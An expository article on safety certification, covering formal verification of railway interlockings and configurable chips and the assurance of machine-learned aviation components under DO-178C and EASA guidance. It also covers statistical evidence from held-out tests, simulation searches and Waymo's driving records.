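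By 2021, they had used SafeCap on 26 interlockings. In six trials, it consistently found known errors, some of them planted, in minutes rather than the weeks that manual checking would take. The other 20 belonged to live projects, in which engineers used SafeCap alongside the usual manual checks and tests. Iliasov and colleagues don't report how many errors it found there, so it is hard to know how much SafeCap added to those checks and tests. According to *The SafeCap trajectory* (Iliasov, Laibinis and Romanovsky, 2023), the UK railway had formally approved SafeCap before this live use, after it succeeded on real projects that were not live.

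### A configurable chip

Kumar and Simon combined proof with a sample of configurations. Their microprocessor had to meet grade D, the strictest in ISO 26262, in every permitted configuration. The ranges they list for its six parameters allow about 161 million configurations, although they say billions. Simulating one configuration took up to a day.

Pairwise testing alone still required millions of runs, mainly because one parameter had 32,767 values. Rules about permitted combinations reduced the number to 89. Since 89 runs can include at most 89 of those values, either the rules forbade nearly all of them or the engineers left most of them out.

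Grouping values that should behave alike reduced the number of runs to 33. Kumar and Simon recommend proving that the values do behave alike, for example by showing that memory access is direct for every address width up to a threshold. The proof covers only the behaviour that someone thought to state, but it is better than an assumption.

Finally, they found that only one block of the circuit used a certain width parameter, and that the block's output affected nothing else on the chip. So they could verify that block separately, by formal proof, for all 11 values of the parameter. Writing the properties took about half a day. The number of runs fell to 17, and those took three and a half days. The same step didn't help with another processor, the Arm Cortex-M0+, because none of its blocks was separate enough.

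Kumar and Simon found nine bugs, eight in the test setup and only one in the design. Unlike the JHipster researchers, they did not run every configuration, so nobody knows how many bugs their 17 runs missed.

### Every variant of a program at once

A software product line is a family of programs that developers build from shared code. The Linux kernel is one example, and it has more than 10,000 features, according to *Automatic and Efficient Variability-Aware Lifting of Functional Programs* (2020). If each feature were an independent on-off choice, there would be about 10³⁰¹⁰ variants.

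An ordinary analysis tool examines one variant at a time, whereas a variability-aware tool goes through the shared code once and records which options make each fact true. Suppose a program sets $d$ to 0 if option A is on and to 4 otherwise, and divides by $d$ if option B is on. The tool finds that the program divides by zero when both are on, then checks whether the rules permit that combination. It does this without building any of the four variants. *Effective Analysis of C Programs by Rewriting Variability* (2017) instead translates the whole family of variants into a single program that ordinary tools can analyse.

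Such methods can handle very large families. *KernelHaven* (2021) reports that researchers analyzed the effects of features in Linux and in an industrial product line of similar size. But many tools in this field check for general faults, such as type errors. A certifier also needs to know whether each variant meets its requirements, and somebody would have to write down those requirements and prove separately that the variants meet them.

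### What a proof leaves open

The limiter proof shows that the fuel command stays below $U$, but not that $U$ is low enough to protect the turbine. Engineers at the physics laboratory CERN have formally checked many industrial control programs, and *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) reports that the problem they found most often was incomplete requirements. The programs behaved as people wanted, but the formal requirements didn't describe that behavior correctly. Attempting a proof can expose such a mistake because the program doesn't match the requirement. If both contain the same mistake, as they did for MCAS, the proof succeeds without exposing it.

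A proof can also rest on a wrong assumption about the hardware or the surroundings. A programmer might write the limiter as two comparisons, returning $L$ if $x < L$, $U$ if $x > U$, and $x$ otherwise. For ordinary numbers and $L \le U$, this gives the same results as the formula. But if a failed sensor leads to an invalid calculation, $x$ may hold the computer's code for "not a number". Both comparisons are then false, so the limiter passes the invalid value towards the valve. Similarly, SafeCap's results depend on installers having wired the trackside equipment as the plans show. Tests on the real equipment are a good way to find such mistakes.

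The proof tool may contain errors too. ProB's developers tested it against more than 500 mathematical laws and found two errors in the compiler they had used to build it. Leuschel and colleagues point out that proving ProB's code correct would not have revealed these errors. *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky, 2025) uses a separate proof program to formalise SafeCap's reasoning rules. This makes a faulty rule less likely, but doesn't rule out a mistake in reading the track plan.

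Scale is another limit. Researchers verified the data for a small Belgian station with a model checker, a tool that explores a system's possible states. *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016) reports that the models of larger stations were too big for the tool to finish in a reasonable time. Induction avoids searching through the states, but someone still has to write down every rule that matters.

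Lecomte and Germain collected 147 rules from the specifications for ETCS, the European train control system. Only 43 could be checked from the track data, and they had written 22 of those formally. Most of the other 104 concern message contents, the onboard computer's behaviour, or operating procedures. They also wrote 60 rules of their own. When they applied 42 rules to data with planted errors, the data broke seven rules, each because of a planted error. Another seven rules had no relevant data to check, and the tool reports these separately so that nobody mistakes them for passes. This is early evidence from the company that sells the tool, and it uses demonstration data. A language model drafted the rules, and people were still reviewing them.

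Even a complete proof of an interlocking's data would leave much of the signalling system unproved. In *Configurable Interlocking Verification*, Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2025) note that SafeCap covers only part of the checking that each site's data need, and that checking the data is only part of checking the whole system. They propose giving each set of proved properties its own name, so that engineers can see which requirements they still have to check in other ways.

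## What is left of the rule when the design is learned from data?

The proofs for limiters and interlockings begin with formulas and rules that people wrote down, but a learned system has few of those. Engineers choose a general form of calculation, usually a neural network, and a training program uses examples to set the numbers in it. A rule that allowed data to be used only for checking a design would forbid this method.

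Developers can still follow part of the rule by writing requirements in advance and keeping the test data separate from the training data. But they have no good substitute for an explanation of why the program should be right on inputs that nobody tried. Partly for that reason, aviation authorities are starting with learned systems whose failures would do limited harm.

### How examples set the weights

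The smallest possible case has one weight, $w$, and calculates $wx$ from an input $x$. Suppose an example says that an input of 2 should give 6. If $w$ starts at 1, the output is 2, which is too low. The training program measures the error as $(wx - y)^2$, where $y$ is the right answer, and moves $w$ a small step in the direction that reduces it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 0.05 \times 2x(wx - y) = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.$$

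The output is now 3.6, and further steps bring $w$ close to 3. If someone had mistyped the 6 as a 10, $w$ would have ended up close to 5. The training code would be the same in both cases, so reviewing it would not reveal the mistake.

A neural network has thousands or millions of weights, arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. Training adjusts all the weights slightly for each batch of examples. The final weights depend on the examples, their order and the random numbers that training started from. Changing a label in the training data is therefore a design change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) took the same view in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, writing that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning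 process behind it.

### Requirements, tracing and coverage

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, of the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, worked through the problem in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. Their example is a hypothetical system that detects airport signs from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. Among other requirements, the network must process a picture within 100 milliseconds, find at least three signs in one picture, and correctly detect more than 95% of signs.

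A programmer could not write a sign detector from these requirements. The network receives each picture as 49,152 numbers, one for each colour at each point, and "red background" doesn't specify which numbers to expect from a sign at dusk, in rain, seen from the side. The training pictures supply that information, so Dmitriev and colleagues count the training set as part of the high-level requirements. This describes the role of the data sensibly, but the training set is an unusual requirement. Reviewers can check each picture's label, but they can't tell from the set what the network should do with any other picture.

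Tracing the design to requirements also stops working. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret individual weights, which limits how far anyone can link them to requirements. Practically no individual weight in a network traces to a requirement, so a missing link doesn't indicate unwanted behaviour as it would in ordinary code. Suppose most of the training pictures of red signs showed them at dusk. The network might then partly rely on darkness to identify a red sign. This behaviour isn't in any requirement, but a reviewer can't find a separate piece of code for it, because the same weights also produce the correct behaviour.

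Structural coverage can't find it either. The code that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every picture. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, so the developer would have no unexecuted code to investigate.

Researchers have proposed other measures, such as counting the units that a set of tests activates. Dmitriev and colleagues say that these need more analysis before anyone can match them to software levels. Even tests that activate every unit would leave many combinations of active units untried. A network with 1,000 units, each either active or not, has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such combinations.

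### Keeping some of the data back

Developers normally divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights. They use the tuning set, which machine-learning engineers call the validation set, to choose between versions of the model, such as versions with different numbers of layers. They use the held-out set, usually called the test set, only to measure the finished model. Reserving the held-out set restores some of the separation between making and checking that conventional software gets when different people write the program and the tests.

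Any guarantee about a learned model's performance on new data depends on keeping the held-out data out of the design. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) make this point in a footnote in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that corrects their earlier report. They say developers must repeat the cycle of training and tuning without using the held-out set. They allow developers to try several models on that set, but only under careful control, because doing so can invalidate the guarantee.

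Choosing the best of a hundred designs by test score is enough to spoil the score, as the fuel-control example showed. Combining designs can spoil it much faster, even if the developer sees only the scores and never the test data. Suppose the held-out set has 100 pictures and the task is to say whether each contains a sign. A developer writes 400 programs that answer yes or no at random, though each always gives the same answer for the same picture. Their scores average 50, and a typical program is about 4 above or below that. The developer reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50, so each is now right on about 54% of the pictures. Taking the majority vote of all 400 gives the right answer for a picture with a probability of about

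$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.54 - 0.5}{0.5/\sqrt{400}}\right) = \Phi(1.6) \approx 0.945,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The vote would score about 94% on the held-out set and 50% on new pictures.

Nobody would do this deliberately, but a team that makes small changes for months and keeps those that raise the score is doing a milder version of it. The damage in practice may be much smaller. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had reused for years (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but the models that had done best on the old sets generally still did best on the new ones. They concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder, and found little sign that reuse was to blame. The old sets were therefore still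 a reasonable way to compare models, but a certifier needs to know how often one particular model fails, and would have been wrong by up to 15 points.

### Are the weights a parameter file?

A neural network's weights fit the description of a parameter file quite well, since they sit outside the program code and change what it does. If DO-178C's rules for separately verifying such a file applied to weights, a manufacturer could retrain the network and load the new weights without verifying the code again.

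Separate verification requires the code to work correctly with every permitted file. A small network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has

$$2^{16{,}000} \approx 10^{4816}$$

possible files. The size of the number isn't the real obstacle, since the fuel control's calibration table had about 10³⁶¹ possible files and a short argument covered all of them. That argument worked because interpolating between two permitted entries always gives a permitted result. Nothing similar holds for detecting signs. If every weight is zero, each value is within its range, but the network gives the same answer for every picture. The claim that the code detects signs with any permitted file is simply false, so no amount of verification could establish it.

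A developer might be able to prove the weaker claim that the code does its multiplications and additions correctly for every permitted file. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't show that the network will detect a sign.

The two objectives for checking a particular file don't help much either. One requires each element to have the correct value. But swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the file without changing the network's behaviour. The units in a layer of 100 can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways that all behave the same, so it makes no sense to ask whether one weight, taken alone, is correct. The other requires verification to cover every element of the file, and a single picture could do that because the network uses practically all its weights for every picture.

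The alternative is to freeze one file and verify it together with the code. The developer then only has to show that this program, with the numbers in that file, meets its requirements. There are still far too many possible pictures to test, but the other 10⁴⁸¹⁶ files no longer need to be verified. Dmitriev and colleagues reach the same result by treating the trained network as the software's design, not as a parameter file. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" models from those that keep learning in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's first approvals will cover only models that stay fixed after deployment.

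Each retraining produces a new design that must be verified. If an engineer corrects one entry in a calibration table, only the readings near that entry change. If the engineer adds one picture to a training set, every weight may change, and nobody can say in advance which answers will be different. Suppose the old network fails on 10 of 1,000 held-out pictures and the retrained one fails on 8. The new network is better overall, but five of its eight failures could be on pictures that the old one got right. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests. If failures on the held-out set prompted the retraining, the developer also needs new held-out data.

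### The runway-sign classifier at level D

Dmitriev and colleagues considered three uses for their sign detector. They judged the least critical use, reading signs aloud to a pilot who can see them anyway, to be level D. The system would be level C if it also warned the crew of a "do not enter" sign and could apply the brakes, and level B or A if it were used on an aircraft that taxied itself.

They couldn't find a public collection of airport sign pictures, so they made their own with FlightGear, a flight simulator, using the airports at San Francisco, Boston, Anchorage and San Diego. They generated about 1,000 pictures, selected 500, and split those at random into 275 for training, 75 for tuning and 150 held out. They also labelled about 50 real images from cockpit videos on YouTube.

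The network soon scored above 99% on the tuning set, but it did worse on the held-out set. The researchers found two main causes of the failures. Some conditions had too few training pictures, and errors in the simulation had slightly misplaced some of the boxes marking the signs. They fixed these problems, increased the data from 100 pictures to 500, and repeated the training and testing until the network passed. They then tested it on the real pictures, and it scored above 99% on the simulated and real test pictures together.

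Correcting a misplaced box is much like correcting a line of code, because someone can explain why the old version was wrong. Adding pictures until the score was high enough is harder to defend, and it meant the final held-out score was no longer an independent check. The researchers also trained the model further on the real images after testing on them, so those images could not serve as independent test data again.

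Because the simulator recorded the same signs from many positions, the random shuffle could put one picture of a sign in the training set and another, taken from slightly further away, in the held-out set. Holding back every picture from one airport would have been a harder and more informative test.

The researchers listed eleven development and verification objectives for level D. The written requirements and the training set together served as the high-level requirements, and colleagues reviewed both. The tests included poor light and lettered objects that weren't signs. The researchers grouped the test pictures by requirement so reviewers could check that each requirement had at least one. They left out loading the software onto aircraft hardware and testing it there, because conventional methods would cover those steps. They concluded that the network could meet all the necessary objectives.

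This conclusion is fair, but it depends on how little level D requires. Level D developers don't have to write low-level requirements or measure structural coverage, so the classifier example leaves both problems unsolved.

The FAA has gone through a similar exercise for a real product. Collins Aerospace wanted to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots with a small neural network, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (who works at Collins) report that the FAA agreed on how the company could show compliance at level D. Testing is easier here than in sign detection because the old algorithm could supply the expected answer for as many inputs as the engineers wanted to try, whereas a person has to label each real picture of a sign.

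### Two networks for level C

For level C, the team added a second network and compared the two. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, made them different in almost every way they could:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Type | YOLOv2, which finds signs in one step | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes places to look |
| Layers in its main part | 19 | 50 |
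| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of pictures | FlightGear | X-Plane, another flight simulator |

Different people built the networks, and the requirements also called for different hardware. A monitor compares the networks' outputs and marks the result as invalid if they differ on the type of sign or if the positions they give for it are too far apart. The researchers argue that in this arrangement the whole system reaches level C, although each network needs only level D.

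The researchers analysed 23 further objectives. By their count, they met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the networks on a PC without testing the final code, and justified the other 5 by the architecture. Those 5 include tracing low-level requirements, test coverage of those requirements and coverage of the code's statements. The researchers did not trace the weights or find a useful measure of coverage. They argued that a second network would make up for the missing evidence.

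This is N-version programming again, and its benefit depends on how often both networks make the same mistake. The researchers report how closely the networks agreed on the position of signs, but not how often both were wrong at the same time. Using separate simulators should reduce shared mistakes, but the same written requirements guided both sets of pictures, and glare or dirt on a real sign could easily make both networks fail, because they trained only on simulated signs.

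The monitor also accepts loose matches. It divides the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and accepts a result of 0.32 or more. Two boxes of the same size can be offset sideways by half their width and still pass, since the result is one third. The researchers chose 0.32 so that the system would give an output at least 95% of the time, so a certifier can infer little from it about how many errors get through. The monitor also can't detect when both networks miss a sign, because they agree that nothing is there. This is the most dangerous failure for a system meant to stop an aircraft at a "do not enter" sign.

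The researchers left the self-taxiing version, at level B or A, for future work. Those levels require more evidence about the internal design and its coverage, which was already missing at level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B, which would rule this version out for now. They also report that EASA will not lower a learned component's level merely because it is part of a larger system, which could make it difficult to get the two-network argument accepted even at level C.

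### What authorities ask for in 2026

EASA addresses the problem with learning assurance, which adapts design assurance to data and training. It is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and works well enough on new and slightly altered inputs.

EASA developed the method in two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software using neural networks. They took the V-shaped diagram that engineers use for ordinary development, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing, and added a second V for learning. Cima and colleagues describe the steps of the resulting W:

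| Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Decides what the learned component must do |
| Data management | Collects, labels and divides the data to suit the requirements |
| Learning process management | Chooses the possible networks, the training tools and the measures of performance |
| Model training | Trains and tunes until one model is best |
| Learning process verification | Measures that model on held-out data and studies its failures |
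| Model implementation | Converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer |
| Inference model verification | Checks speed, memory use and whether the conversion made the answers worse |
| Independent data and learning verification | Checks that the data matched the requirements and that nobody misused them |
| Requirements verification | Checks the whole system against its requirements |

None of this is a settled standard yet. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, another standards organisation, has worked since 2019 on a document that EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft. The first edition will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in service, and only up to level C. It treats the model and the code that prepares its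 data as a single unit, the "machine learning constituent", which developers then build into the aircraft's software or hardware under the existing standards.

An SAE ballot on the draft in spring 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The supporting report of worked examples is due in mid-2027.

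EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation that respond to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its replies. A second proposal, still to come, will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released new draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to systems that work with little or no human involvement. Meanwhile, applicants can agree special conditions with EASA case by case.

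The FAA has no equivalent set of rules and considers applications individually. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

The car industry already has a document on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't see through fog. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the learned component, manage the data through its own life cycle, and monitor the system in use. They must also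 present an argument linking the evidence to the safety claims, which makes the approach closer to a safety case than DO-178C's.

### Design, or careful handling of data?

People who see learning assurance as a form of design can point to decisions that someone has to justify. For the level C classifier, the researchers wrote data requirements covering airports, weather, time of day, distance and camera position. They tagged each picture with the requirements it met and used a tool to show how many pictures met each one.

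Written data requirements let a reviewer find mistakes without running the network. The classifier's data requirements specify pictures taken from 10 to 16 metres away, but the system is supposed to recognise any sign within 75 metres, so a reviewer can ask what happens at 50 metres. The listed conditions also have 1,296 combinations, of which the 500 FlightGear pictures could include at most 39%. A reviewer could reasonably ask for a covering array.

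Sceptics can reply that these requirements describe the examples, not what the network does with them. Two networks trained on the same approved pictures may respond differently to a new one, and the data requirements wouldn't explain why. SAE International and EUROCAE accept part of this criticism in their presentation, acknowledging that people can't directly understand a complex model or trace its low-level design to the system's purpose. Dmitriev and colleagues compared DO-178C's objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance and found that learning assurance had no counterpart for several objectives they couldn't meet directly, including tracing and structural coverage.

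The FAA has a different objection to ED-324: it focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants requirements, with evidence, for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour outside the operating domain. For ordinary software, the FAA does almost the reverse and relies on the development process. Measuring the finished model makes sense at level D, where an error in a few per cent of cases may be tolerable, but at level A no feasible test could show that the model meets the target.

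Choosing the operating conditions, the examples and the form of the network looks like design, because engineers can give reasons for their choices and reviewers can dispute them. Deriving the weights from the examples doesn't look like design, and none of these processes explains why it gives the right behaviour on inputs that fall between the examples. An authority that accepts a learned system therefore has to rely more on measurements of the finished model than it would for a program that someone could explain.

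## How far can held-out data, driving records and proof support a learned system?

An authority that can't trace how a network reaches its outputs can still ask how often the network is wrong. A score on held-out data estimates this for conditions like those in the data. A driving record estimates it for the roads and software that produced the record. As of mid-2026, the largest driving record supports strong claims about injury crashes but not about fatal ones. A proof can cover every input in a region, but only for requirements that someone can write as a formula.

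### A bad condition inside a good average

Suppose a network reads airport signs correctly in 99.5% of ordinary pictures, but in only 60% of pictures with a low sun behind the sign. If 1% of the held-out pictures have a low sun, the score is

$$0.99 \times 99.5\% + 0.01 \times 60\% \approx 99.1\%,$$

which meets a requirement of 99%. An airline then uses the system at an airport where evening arrivals taxi towards the sunset, and 20% of the pictures have a low sun. The accuracy there is

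$$0.8 \times 99.5\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 91.6\%.$$

The held-out data was used properly and the network is the same, but the score was an average over a different mix of conditions from the one at this airport.

Engineers could calculate a separate score for low sun if someone had recorded the sun's position for each picture and there were enough low-sun pictures. In a held-out set of 1,000, about ten would have a low sun. If the network got eight of those right, its true accuracy in low sun could easily be 60% or 95%. The score provides no evidence about conditions missing from the set, such as snow.

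### Putting probabilities on the operating domain

The obvious remedy is to make the test data match the conditions of use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows the effect of a mismatch, using a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a customer there would get 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the cat and dog results according to how common each animal is there.

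Wiesbrock's main subject is obstacle detection for driverless trains, where the description has to cover track curves, signals, weather, road crossings and people. An engineer lists the things that can appear, divides each into classes (strong, moderate or weak wind, for example), and states how common each class is. Simple rules describe how one feature depends on another. A program then calculates the probability of every combination, and testers draw test cases according to those probabilities. Ideally, the engineer keeps dividing until the network is equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same class. Wiesbrock admits this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

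Testers of conventional software have drawn inputs from operational profiles for decades, as they did for the Sizewell B reactor, so the paper is wrong to call the need for representative tests "genuinely new". The size of the profile is new, because a reactor protection system responds to a limited set of plant conditions, while a camera on a train may see almost anything.

Learned systems also need more tests than the $3/n$ rule suggests, because that rule assumes a clean run and a network will usually fail sometimes. Suppose the required failure probability is 10⁻⁴ and the network actually achieves half that. It has only about a 22% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that tolerates some failures. For small failure probabilities, it simplifies to approximately

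$$n \approx \left(\frac{a\sqrt{p} + b\sqrt{p_0}}{p_0 - p}\right)^2.$$

Here $p_0$ is the required failure probability and $p$ is the expected one. The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good network and of accepting a bad one. If both risks are 5%, $a$ and $b$ are both 1.645, and the example needs about 315,000 labelled test cases.

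Important groups need separate tests. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 10⁸. It misses one light-skinned person in 10¹⁰ and two dark-skinned people in 10⁸, so it just about meets the limit on average if the groups are the same size. Showing that a detector meets the limit for each group would take some 300 million failure-free tests per group.

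Wiesbrock also makes the stronger claim that nobody can fix a fault in a trained network as they would fix a program bug, because there is no faulty line to find and engineers don't know which weights led to the wrong answer. The claim needs some qualification, since engineers can retrain the network until it gets the failed picture right, and they can sometimes explain the fault, as with the misplaced boxes in the runway-sign data. But retraining may also change other answers, and they can't predict which.

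Wiesbrock concludes that a single failed test doesn't show that a network is defective, and that we can judge it only from statistics over many tests. That is reasonable for a network that tells cats from dogs, but in safety work one failure in 10,000 still deserves an investigation, since it may be the first sign of a condition that makes the network fail, such as a low sun.

### Searching for failures on the approach to a runway

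*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a network that finds the runway in camera pictures, developed as part of Xwing's work on an autonomous cargo aircraft. The hazard assessment put the network at level C, with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach.

They took some care to make the test data independent and relevant. No landing had pictures in both the training and held-out sets, and developers had no access to the held-out pictures. They also trained the network on all 65 airports where the company's aircraft operated, so that it would not be used on an unfamiliar runway in service. This makes good results more likely at those airports but provides little evidence about performance at others.

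The held-out set had 3,488 pictures, but they came from only nine flights. If each flight counts as one trial and the network had passed all nine, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability would still be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/9} \approx 28\%.$$

Durand and colleagues used simulated pictures and a method called Bayesian safety validation to get closer to 10⁻⁴. The program runs a few tests and fits a map of how likely the network is to fail in each condition. It then picks more tests, mainly in conditions where failure looks likely or the map is uncertain. After enough tests, it weights the map by how often each condition occurs to get an overall failure probability.

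Their example varied only the distance to the runway and the angle of descent. They stopped the search after only 33 rounds to show what an applicant could do with a bad result. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. The applicant could limit use of the network to within two nautical miles of the runway, where the map showed that it worked well enough. Or developers could improve the network, knowing in general terms where it failed but without seeing the pictures it failed on.

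Limiting the network to short distances is a repair that people can explain and conventional code can enforce. The estimated failure probability is less convincing. A short search like this can't show a probability of 10⁻⁴ unless the map is right about the conditions between the tests, and the map assumes that nearby conditions give similar results. The estimate also leaves out anything the engineers didn't vary, such as fog or a closed runway painted with crosses, and it depends on how closely simulated pictures match real ones. Durand and colleagues suggest checking some of the test points with real flights.

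### Counting conditions, and counting neurons

Counting t-way combinations can reveal gaps in a data set before anyone runs the network. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (2021), by Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker, measures what share of the possible combinations of conditions a data set contains. Suppose each picture has a label for weather (clear, rain or fog), light (day, dusk or night) and track (straight or curved). There are 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs of values. If the data lack only fog at night and fog on curves, they cover 19 pairs, or about 90%.

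Knowing which two pairs are missing is more useful than knowing the percentage. Lanus and colleagues also compared data sets by finding combinations that occur in one but not the other. A developer could use this comparison before moving a system to a new place, to see which local conditions are missing from the training data.

One picture of fog at night is enough to cover that pair of conditions, so full coverage doesn't mean that the network has learned to handle them together. Coverage also depends on the labels. If the pictures aren't labelled for low sun, nobody would notice that low-sun pictures were missing.

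Wiesbrock is right that combinatorial test sets give a misleading score, because they include rare and common cases in the wrong proportions. Developers can still use these sets to look for failures. If every condition that matters has enough tests, they can then estimate how often the network will fail by weighting the results by how often each condition occurs, as in the dogs and cats example.

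Other researchers have tried to measure test quality by the activity tests produce inside the network. In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates, as a counterpart to statement coverage. Others added versions modelled on MC/DC. Researchers hoped that tests which activated more units would find more faults.

Later work gives little support for this. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test sets designed to raise neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, contained pictures that looked less natural, and led the network to give a narrower range of answers. A plausible explanation is that strange pictures easily activate unusual units but are not where the important failures occur. A reviewer also can't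 use an inactive unit to find something like the forgotten maintenance routine in the fuel control, because there is no requirement to compare the unit with.

### 275 million miles

Driving records avoid the problem of imitating real conditions. The best-known estimate of how long a record must be comes from Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the $3/n$ rule, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse takes

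$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the fleet would have to cause or suffer nearly a hundred deaths first.

In 2016 it seemed impossible to drive these distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost the same as the distance in the first calculation.

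But the record includes at least one death. According to a Tucson news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road, and died after another car hit them and drove off. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but human crash figures include collisions of this kind, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

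Even if that was the only fatal crash, the 95% upper limit would be about $4.7/n$, or 1.7 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. The comparison is rough because the human rate counts deaths, while the fleet's counts each of its vehicles involved in a fatal crash, which makes the fleet look worse. The human rate is also national, so it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't publish a separate comparison for them.

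### Injury crashes in five cities

Injuries are common enough to measure. Waymo's figures for crashes that injured anyone, inside or outside its cars, are as follows:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
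| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

That is about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had over 1,000. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are 3 and about 58. These differences are too large to be due to chance, so any serious doubt has to be about whether the comparison is fair.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human benchmark because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025),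 which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

Some of the safety benefit of driverless cars comes from their often being empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used federal crash reports from every US operator and found that 52% of crashes involving driverless cars happened with nobody aboard. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with a passenger, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% rarer.

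Other critics, whom Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites, say that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet of older ones mostly shows the value of automatic braking. Insurance data weaken this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. (The insurer Swiss Re did that study together with Waymo.)

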